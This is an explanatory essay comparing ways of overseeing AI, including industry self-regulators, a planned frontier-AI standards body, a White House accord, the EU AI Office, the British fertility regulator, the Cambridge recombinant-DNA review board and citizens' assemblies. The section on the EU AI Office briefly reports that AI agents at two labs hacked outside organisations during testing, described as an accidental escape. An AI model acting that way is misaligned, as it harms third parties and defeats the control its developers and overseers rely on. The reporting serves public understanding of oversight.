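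Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to belong, perhaps because they had more to gain from a respectable label.

The comparison with non-members is essential. Suppose members cut their emissions by 30% in a decade while similar non-members cut theirs by 40%. The association could truthfully advertise the 30%, even though the programme had achieved nothing. An AI standards body could make the same mistake by crediting itself with every improvement its members made. King and Lenox couldn't randomly assign companies to the programme, so members may have differed from non-members in unmeasured ways.

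Later work by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger supports the finding on pollution. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that the programme raised members' toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that it cut accidents by about two-thirds. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution harms the neighbours. If so, AI companies may be quite good at policing failures that hurt themselves, such as theft of their models, and worse at policing harm to other people.

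### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modelling their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that an American organisation test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea.

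The fullest public account of its functions is 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the American news site The Information. The authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
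- certify auditors.

The working group hadn't decided whether the authority would test models itself. CAISI, a federal office, already does some testing of AI models, but some members doubted that it had the resources.

Candidates for the top jobs included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the investor David Friedberg, and two former White House advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation and Beth Barnes, who founded the AI-testing nonprofit METR, were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached some of these people. Christiano also advises CAISI, so if appointed he would have had ties to a company under review, its industry overseer and the government's testers.

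*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies originally wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 reports that Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had opposed it. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against such a body. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

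The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the companies had gone ahead without the government and hoped to launch the group by early 2027. They do not appear to have launched it by early December. Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. Without a regulator like the SEC above it or a law that makes membership compulsory, the group would have FINRA's form but only about as much power as Responsible Care had in the 1990s.

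### The White House Accord

As an alternative, Zuckerberg proposed and drafted a one-page agreement. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon had people at the White House lunch but didn't sign, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026).

Each company promised internal controls on its models, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a committee of its board to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that some of the companies were already doing some of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no penalties and, at first, no deadlines.

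The companies agreed on dates on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a timetable for technical safety controls |
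| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check. That could be useful if they help make the standards stricter, but auditors who help write a standard become less independent when judging it. The companies have not agreed on a date for finishing the audits, and they promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

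The dates still make the accord better than it was in September, because in January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He supervised a real self-regulator when he ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

### Who could punish a breach?

| Overseer | Who funds it | Who can punish a company that disobeys |
| --- | --- | --- |
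| Oversight Board | Meta | Nobody, beyond public criticism |
| FINRA | Brokerage firms | FINRA, with the SEC above it |
| INPO | Nuclear operators | Insurers and peers, with the NRC behind them |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Chemical companies | In practice, nobody |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Probably AI companies | Not decided |
| White House Accord | Each company pays for its own controls | Nobody under the accord itself |

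The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still enforce the accord indirectly, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. A law firm's memo, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), argued that the FTC could use this power to enforce promises an earlier group of companies had made to the White House. If OpenAI advertised an independent audit that never took place, for instance, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. A vague promise such as "robust internal controls" would be much harder to prove false.

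The FTC seems unlikely to try. In December 2025 it set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing company, which Mintz (2026) describes as part of a broader move away from expansive enforcement. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice-chair of the task force, so he will know about missed deadlines.

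California law may offer a stronger way to hold companies to their promises, because SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. If a company included its promise of an outside audit in that framework, the promise would probably become legally binding, not just a moral commitment. Including it would also be good evidence that the company meant it.

Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. An injured person can bring a lawsuit without depending on an official who may be friendly to the developer. But lawsuits come after the injury, and courts have barely begun to settle who is liable for what an AI agent does.

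### Expertise and exclusion

The main arguments for an industry body are skill and speed. Hassabis argues that it would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract world-class staff and pay for the computing power for large tests. Government offices struggle to match AI companies' salaries. A private body can also change a test in weeks, while a legislature may need years. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety.

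BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* makes a more careful case. The organisation runs self-regulation programmes for other industries, so it has an interest in the idea. It argues that an independent party must be able to assess whether a company has kept its commitments, and that letting someone review a model isn't enough. The accord's auditors could meet that test if the companies give them access and let them report freely.

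Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objects to who writes the guardrails and whose interests they protect, not to the need for them. Cohere competes with these labs and came last in the comparison of safety frameworks, so it has its own reasons to dislike their standards, but Gomez could still be right about the danger of a cartel.

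Companies in other industries have also swayed the private bodies that set their standards. In 1980 an American association that writes fire-safety codes was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Many cities and states automatically turned the association's code into law. The largest maker of steel pipes and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. They said throughout that their concern was safety. The Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against the company in 1988.

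A standard can also favour big companies even if nobody intends it to. If testing and audits cost $5 million a year, they would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million and 25% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. The Standards Authority would reduce this problem by starting with the most capable models. 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers would probably be outside the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. They would avoid the cost at first, but might later have to follow rules that three competitors wrote without their input.

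Government oversight would help here too. The SEC can refuse to approve a FINRA rule if it finds that the rule unfairly harms competition. FINRA's board must also have more public members than industry members. Those public members are mostly former officials, professors and executives from other fields. The people reportedly being considered to lead the Standards Authority have similar careers, and the reported plans include no seats for customers, workers or ordinary citizens.

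## How do public regulators combine experts and lay members?

Since 1991, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has licensed every British clinic and laboratory that creates or uses human embryos outside the body. Lay members always hold most of its seats, and British law bars fertility doctors and embryo researchers from its top two posts. The HFEA therefore has a long record of lay people helping to regulate a specialist science.

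In 1982, four years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the British government appointed a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee recommended a licensing body with a lay chair and a ban on keeping embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament enacted both in 1990. Parliament therefore settled the most contested moral question itself and left the regulator to judge clinics and research projects within that limit.

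### Who sits on the fertility authority

*The Authority*, the first schedule to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, sets the membership rules. The chair and deputy chair must never have been doctors, worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or helped to commission or fund research on them. People with those backgrounds must fill at least a third of the other seats, but fewer than half. On a board of 14, four or five members come from the field and the rest are lay. The rule for the Human Tissue Authority, which regulates the use of organs and tissue, is slightly looser. *The human tissue authority*, a schedule to a later law, requires at least half the members to have no professional interest in the work.

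Lay members of the HFEA are outsiders to fertility medicine, but they aren't a cross-section of the public. They apply for the job and are asked to demonstrate skills and experience, according to *Member of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority information pack for applicants*. Past chairs include a law professor and a historian.

The health secretary appoints every member of the HFEA, for up to three years at a time. The law allows removal only for reasons such as long absence, unfitness or bankruptcy, so a minister can't dismiss members over a licensing decision but can decline to reappoint them. Governments can also threaten the whole body, as ministers did in 2010 when they proposed abolishing the HFEA and giving its work to other agencies. They dropped the plan in 2013.

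Members with an interest in a licence must disclose it and normally stay out of the decision. If they take part anyway, the decision has no legal effect. This rule is much stricter than anything that applies to OpenAI's Foundation, where most directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee.

### What the fertility authority can inspect and stop

Creating or storing embryos without a licence is a crime. Inspectors visit each clinic about every two years and can examine its records and equipment. The HFEA then splits licensing decisions between two bodies, and its *Standing orders* (2026) sets separate procedures for each. Senior staff on an Executive Licensing Panel handle routine renewals. A Licence Committee of authority members takes the harder cases, so lay members can spend their time on disputes.

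The HFEA can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it. In March 2024 it suspended the licence of a fertility centre at Homerton hospital in London after errors in freezing had destroyed some patients' embryos. The centre could finish treatments already under way but couldn't start new ones. The HFEA can't fine a clinic, so it has few options between a warning and a penalty that also hurts patients. It has asked for wider powers.

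Most of the regulator's money comes from the clinics, largely as a fee for each treatment, and the health department pays the rest. Clinics can't avoid the fee by leaving, as a company could leave a voluntary standards body, because they would then have to stop treating patients. But the regulator's income rises with the amount of treatment it permits, which gives it a mild reason to be lenient.

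### From a public consultation to a licence

Mitochondrial donation shows how the HFEA divides a hard decision between scientists, the public and Parliament. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, carry a little DNA of their own. Children inherit this DNA from their mothers, and faults in it can cause fatal disease. Doctors can move the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. The child has DNA from three people, though the donor supplies only 37 of roughly 20,000 genes. A daughter can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA on to her children.

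British law forbade doctors to implant embryos altered in this way. In 2008 Parliament let ministers propose an exception, which would need another vote.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| September–December 2012 | The HFEA consults the public |
| March 2013 | It tells ministers that there is general support, if the technique is safe enough and regulated |
| February–May 2014 | The health department consults on draft regulations |
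| 3 February 2015 | The House of Commons approves them by 382 votes to 128 |
| 24 February 2015 | The House of Lords approves them by 280 votes to 48 |
| 29 October 2015 | The regulations take effect |
| 15 December 2016 | The HFEA agrees to let clinics apply for cautious use |
| March 2017 | It grants the first licence, to a clinic in Newcastle |
| July 2025 | The Newcastle team reports eight births |

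To consult the public, the HFEA held workshops in Newcastle, Cardiff and London, where participants met twice to learn about the technique and discuss it. It also commissioned a survey of nearly 1,000 people and ran public meetings, a focus group for patients and a questionnaire open to anyone. Opposition was much stronger in the questionnaire, which drew more than 1,800 replies. People with firm convictions had the most reason to answer it, and Facebook had the same problem when it let users vote. Critics accused the HFEA of giving too much weight to the more favourable results. The workshops were probably a better guide to what the public would think after learning more, but the organisers chose what the participants learned.

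A panel of scientists reviewed safety separately, both before and after Parliament voted. In 2016 it reported that a few faulty mitochondria carried over with the mother's DNA could occasionally multiply, so it recommended the technique only for women with no good alternative. The HFEA adopted that advice, and a committee must still approve each patient. The committee had approved 35 patients by July 2025.

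Four and a half years passed between the start of the consultation and the first licence, and some families lost their chance of a healthy child in that time. Meanwhile, in 2016, a New York doctor announced that his team had treated a woman in Mexico, where no rules stopped him, and that she had given birth to a boy. A careful national regulator can't prevent treatment abroad, but Britain's gave the country a treatment whose legality nobody seriously disputes and whose results doctors follow up.

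### The Cambridge residents who judged genetic engineering

The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board had far fewer expert members and took much less time. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Some scientists feared that a modified microbe might escape and spread disease. The city council held two crowded hearings. On 7 July it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by three months.

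The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He decided to rely on residents who had no stake in the research, and explained his reasons in a letter to the council that August (City of Cambridge, 1976). He thought a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would have encouraged both camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of biologists, because the dispute was among biologists and almost all of them had firm opinions.

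Sullivan named nine residents, according to Cramer's contemporary report, *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, although Cambridge Day later counted seven. They included a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, and a public health nurse. None had done biological research, but several had medical backgrounds. The city's health commissioner was the first chair, and another member was a doctor specialising in infectious diseases. Sullivan chose the members himself, and a lottery would have been unlikely to produce a group so well suited to a question about infection.

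The board could hire consultants, with Sullivan's approval, and ask the universities for laboratory plans and reports from their safety committees. It met twice a week for about four months, although it had originally been given two. Members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

They agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much American biology. The council put almost all of their recommendations into law on 7 February 1977, by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) added several conditions to the federal rules:

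- Laboratories had to write a safety manual and train all their staff.
- Each university's safety committee needed a member from the laboratory technicians and at least one from the community, whom the city's health board should approve.
- Experiments at P3, the second-strictest of four levels of physical containment, had to use specially weakened microbes.
- Universities had to try to detect whether those microbes survived in their workers' bodies, and to report unusual illnesses to the city.

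The ordinance also banned the most hazardous class of experiments. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, which would have been a small sum for Harvard, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

The change from a 5–4 vote to a 9–0 vote is good evidence that the board helped settle the dispute, though the two votes were on different questions. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said the members had "exercised sober judgement", and his colleague Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed by the board, according to The Harvard Crimson.

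The board had weaknesses too. Cambridge Day writes that the scientists in favour had the more polished argument and the existing data on their side. A panel with no expertise might find it hard to tell those two advantages apart. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA in those years, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had ignored the possibility that someone would deliberately make a dangerous organism. The members mostly studied containment and accidents because Sullivan's instructions had asked about those, and whoever writes a lay panel's question has a great deal of influence over what the panel notices.

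Cambridge's council later revived the board to consider commercial production (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). Some of the board's approach survives in the city's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), which still forbids work at the highest level of containment and requires laboratories to report a hazardous release within 24 hours. The city became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the rules didn't drive the industry away. But the ban did send some work elsewhere. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert took an experiment with the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory, because American rules then required the highest containment for it.

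### One outsider among the experts

A university safety committee with a single community representative is quite different from a board of residents, and medical research has much more experience with the first arrangement. American research ethics boards, which must approve most federally funded studies on people, need at least five members, including at least one non-scientist and at least one person with no other tie to the institution. The same person can fill both roles, so a board can meet the rule with one outsider and four of the institution's own scientists.

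Studies suggest that these outsiders have limited influence. Sengupta and Lo (2003) interviewed non-scientists and outside members at American universities. Most valued the work, but some said that scientists had dismissed their views, and many wanted more training. Lidz and colleagues, in *The Participation of Community Members on Medical Institutional Review Boards* (2012), used recordings of meetings at leading medical centres and found that boards were less likely to ask community members than other members to lead the review of a study. The lead reviewer reads the proposal most closely and presents it to the others, so leading a review matters at least as much as having a vote.

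Outside members can still help with some tasks, such as spotting a consent form that makes no sense to someone without a degree. But that is a much smaller role than deciding whether the study should happen at all. The HFEA avoids this problem by giving lay members a majority and the chair.

### When the regulator depends on the company's knowledge

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator has strong powers but too little knowledge of its own. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. For the MAX, the FAA first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The transport department's inspector general reported that about 1,500 Boeing employees did this kind of work, while an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

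The MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know about the change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The software contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

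The FAA had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX at any time. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it three days after the second crash, by which time most other countries had already done so.

Engineers with no loyalty to Boeing might have found the fault in MCAS. Lay members almost certainly would not have, but one who saw the estimate of 15 crashes could have asked why the aircraft was still carrying passengers, which takes no engineering degree. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and gave those employees more protection from pressure by their managers.

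Delegation can be reasonable, since the FAA would need thousands more engineers to repeat all of Boeing's work. AI regulators face a harder version of this problem because developers run most of the tests on their own models.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office is the strongest of the public bodies that now examine AI models. It can demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model in the EU. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine a company for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or refusing access. A provider can release a model without the office's permission, whereas a British fertility clinic needs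 its regulator's permission before offering treatment.

These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the office soon used the mildest of them, the request for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office considered the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified the two companies, which Virkkunen had not named.

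Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month, though the decision might be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company or made a finding against them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

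The companies have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act does cover "testing in real world conditions", but it defines this as a trial set up to gather data, which doesn't describe an accidental escape very well.

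If the defence succeeds, Europe's regulator would have its greatest powers only after the stage at which these models caused harm. The HFEA and the Cambridge board avoided this gap because both governed the research itself.

In the European system, a scientific panel of experts can warn the AI Office about dangerous models. An advisory forum includes companies, academics and civil society groups. Neither body has seats for ordinary citizens.

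### The British and American testers

Britain's AI Security Institute has expertise but no comparable powers. The government founded it in November 2023, and it has found dozens of weaknesses by testing models before release. It has recruited talented engineers despite paying less than AI companies. But as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), it can't force a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. It also can't forbid a release. Because it needs a company's permission to test the next model, it has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

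Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to change this. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British policy, including no legal right of access to models, no power to stop dangerous activity, and no controls on training or on the models that companies use internally.

Public testers can make mistakes too. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute itself had reported one of the summer's incidents with AI agents. A regulator that runs powerful models also needs someone to check how it contains them.

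The American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was CAISI until the Trump administration replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in official language. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes the centre's main tools as voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The centre had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI by June 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreements let it test models before and after release. It needs no agreement to test an open-weight model, and it has assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It can't compel a developer to hand over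 a closed model, and it can't block a release.

CAISI also has two jobs that could conflict. It tests American models for danger and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". An official who finds a serious fault in an American model might hesitate to publicise it while a colleague is arguing that Europe regulates too much.

CAISSI's independence from the president is weakening. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to two White House officials whom the commerce secretary had invited to help manage the centre. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. Closer supervision could help agencies work together,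 and it gives more control to an elected president. But it also makes it easier for a president who opposes slowing AI down to discourage unwelcome findings.

The public has little way to judge the tests. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISSI is more open about its methods. NIST has invited public comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guide to measuring how much a model helps people carry out a task, though most commenters will probably be specialists.

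### What each arrangement gives up

The pace of the older cases is the hardest part to apply to AI. Narayan told Parliament that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would grow about 2.6-fold in the seven months between Cambridge's moratorium and its ordinance, and nearly 1,800-fold in the four and a half years that mitochondrial donation took. The trend may not last that long, but a regulator that studies each new ability for years would always be judging obsolete models.

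A simple limit set in advance can last a long time. The UK Parliament adopted the 14-day rule for research on human embryos in 1990, about 25 years before scientists could keep embryos alive for nearly that long. Inspectors can check compliance by looking at a date, but there is no similarly easy test yet for whether an AI model is too dangerous to train.

| Body | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Access to secrets | Public voice | Power to stop an activity |
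| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fertility authority | Ministers appoint members; clinics pay most of the cost | Specialists hold a minority of seats and advise the rest | Years for a new technique | Legal right to inspect | Lay majority and public consultations | Can refuse, suspend or revoke a licence |
| Cambridge board | Residents with no stake, chosen by the city manager | Some medical knowledge; the rest learned from witnesses | About four months | Could ask the universities for plans | Residents made the recommendation | None itself; the council could ban research |
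| Research ethics boards | Usually part of the institution they oversee | Mostly scientists | Usually weeks | See the full research plan | Often one or two outsiders | Can refuse a study |
| FAA and Boeing | Formally independent, but relied on Boeing's staff | Mostly Boeing's | About five years for the 737 MAX | Legal right, but missed a crucial change | No lay members | Could ground the aircraft, and did so late |
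| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission | Own staff and a scientific panel | First requests within about ten weeks of gaining its powers | Can demand documents and access to models | Organised groups advise; no citizens' seats | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of government; needs developers' goodwill | Strong technical staff | Can test before release | Only what companies agree to share | No citizens' seats | None |
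| CAISSI | Part of government, with growing White House control | Government testers and outside partners | Can test before release | Only what companies agree to share, plus open models | Written comments on draft guidance | None |

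## What have citizens' assemblies achieved, on AI and before it?

The public bodies that examine AI models have no seats for ordinary citizens, but governments have often asked randomly chosen citizens about other subjects, from abortion to city planning. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext. Members have usually discussed the issue carefully and often agreed, but politicians have been much less reliable about acting on their recommendations.

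### How an assembly works

Organisers normally select members through two lotteries. The first picks thousands of addresses to invite, and the second picks members from the people who volunteer. Climate Assembly UK, which six parliamentary committees commissioned in 2019, sent 30,000 letters, and about 6% of them produced a volunteer. A computer then drew 110 of the volunteers so that the group matched the population in age, sex, education, ethnicity, region and concern about climate change.

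Suppose 600 people volunteer for 100 seats, only 90 of them are under 30, and people under 30 should hold 20 seats. Each young volunteer then has a 22% chance of a seat and each older one a 16% chance. This corrects for young people's reluctance to volunteer, but not for traits that nobody measured. If people who trust the government are more likely to answer its letters, for example, the assembly will contain too many of them.

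Members hear from experts and campaigners, question them, and talk in groups of about eight. A facilitator at each table keeps confident speakers from taking over. Members then draft recommendations and vote on them, often by secret ballot and sometimes with a threshold well above 50%. The body that commissioned the assembly receives a report of the recommendations and, if it has promised to, replies to each one.

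In a 2020 review, the OECD found that the average citizens' assembly had 90 members, who met for about 19 days over 11 months. Citizens' juries, a smaller version, averaged 34 people and four days. Climate Assembly UK had a budget of about £520,000, while a similar French convention cost more than €5 million.

The OECD had data on what happened afterwards for only 55 of the nearly 300 cases in its review. In about three-quarters of those, the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations. That figure probably overstates how well assemblies do in general, because a government that ignored an assembly's recommendations has little reason to keep a record of what happened to them.

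### Ireland's abortion referendum

From 1983, the Irish constitution gave a fetus the same right to life as its mother, which made almost all abortion illegal. After governments had avoided the question for years, parliament set up an assembly in 2016 with 99 citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. Its members spent five weekends on abortion. In April 2017, 87% voted against keeping the clause as it stood, and 64% voted that abortion should be legal without a woman having to give a reason. Most of that 64% wanted a limit at 12 or 22 weeks of pregnancy.

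A parliamentary committee then backed a 12-week limit, and the government called a referendum. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved the change, knowing that the government planned a law with that limit. The assembly's opinion was therefore close to the country's, though many politicians at the time thought its proposals far too liberal.

The assembly probably influenced politicians more than voters. In an exit poll by the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they hadn't changed their minds in the previous five years. A majority may well have supported change already, but nobody in government had been willing to rely on that support.

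Ireland's later record is less impressive. In 2021 an assembly on gender equality recommended new constitutional wording on families and care. The government put its own, weaker wording on care to a referendum in March 2024, and 73.9% of voters rejected it. An amendment on the family was also rejected, with 67.7% voting against. The result is little evidence of how voters would have treated the assembly's own text, but it shows that they won't necessarily support a government's version of an assembly's proposal.

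### Counting France's 149 proposals

President Emmanuel Macron set up the Citizens' Convention for the Climate after mass protests that began over a fuel tax. Its 150 members met for seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020 to work out how France could fairly cut its emissions by 40% from their 1990 level. They agreed on 149 proposals, most by large majorities. Macron had promised to submit the proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly as regulations.

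He rejected three of them, including a speed limit of 110 km/h on motorways. His government and parliament changed many others:

| What the citizens proposed | What became law |
| --- | --- |
| End domestic flights where a train takes less than 4 hours | A ban where a train takes less than 2.5 hours |
| Tax new cars heavier than 1,400 kg | A tax on those heavier than 1,800 kg |
| Make owners fully renovate inefficient homes by 2040 | A gradual ban on renting out the least efficient homes |

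Ministers counted more than 100 of the proposals as carried out or under way. Reporterre, an environmental news site, calculated in March 2021 that the government had taken up only 10% unchanged. Both counts can be right, because ministers can count the flight ban as carried out while critics count it as watered down. Reporterre also published its figure before parliament passed the main climate law that August. Alina Averchenkova and colleagues at the London School of Economics later judged that the government had carried out about a fifth of the proposals fully and about half in part, a total of about 105, which is close to the ministers' figure.

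These counts don't measure how much the proposals mattered, because a rule about advertising and the renovation of millions of homes each count as one proposal. The members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. They had deliberated for months and reached broad agreement, but the government had never shared their views, and Macron's promise made that look like a betrayal.

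### Permanent bodies in East Belgium and Paris

Most assemblies disband after they report, so they can't check what happens next. East Belgium, a German-speaking region of about 80,000 people, has a Citizens' Council that can. The region's parliament voted unanimously to create it in 2019. Its 24 members serve for 18 months. They choose topics and call a separate assembly of 25 to 50 randomly selected residents to study each one. Council members come from earlier assemblies, so they know how the process works.

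Parliament must discuss each assembly's recommendations with the assembly's members and give reasons for refusing any. The council then tracks what the government does about those it accepts. Parliament still makes the decision, but citizens choose the questions that assemblies consider, which sponsors usually do themselves.

Paris has had a permanent assembly of 100 residents, chosen by lottery for one-year terms, since 2021. They can draft bills with help from city officials and councillors. In July 2024 the Council of Paris passed the first such bill, which contained 20 measures on homelessness.

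Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, wrote about the Paris assembly in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays. According to the collection's summary, joint drafting by citizens and legislators makes policy more durable. That is plausible, because councillors who have helped write a bill are less likely to gut it later. But joint drafting also lets them remove ideas they dislike before anyone outside the process sees them. Chwalisz helped design permanent assemblies, so she isn't a neutral judge of them.

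These two bodies are the closest existing thing to the standing council some people propose for AI, but neither regulates an industry. Both work on subjects such as housing and nursing care, where a delay of several months does limited harm.

### What controlled studies show

Assembly members often say they learned a lot and changed their minds, but they might have done so anyway by following the news. Researchers account for this by comparing members with similar people who didn't take part.

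Kevin Esterling, Michael Neblo and David Lazer randomly assigned Americans to an online discussion of immigration with their own member of Congress, to background reading alone, or to neither. People offered the discussion learned more about immigration policy than the others did. In 2019 James Fishkin of Stanford and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend, and asked them and a comparison group the same questions. The voters who met moved closer together on the issues that had most divided Democrats and Republicans, and felt more warmly towards the other party. Fishkin invented this kind of event, so he has an interest in its success, but the comparison group makes the result fairly persuasive.

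How much discussion changes people's opinions depends on the subject. In an experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, half the participants first discussed an airport expansion and the other half first discussed a plan for towns to share tax revenue, so researchers could compare people who had discussed a subject with people who hadn't yet. Discussion barely changed opinions about the airport, which residents had argued over for years, but it substantially changed opinions about tax sharing. AI is probably more like tax sharing, since few people have settled views on how to regulate it. An AI assembly could teach its members a lot, but whoever writes the briefing could also sway them quite easily.

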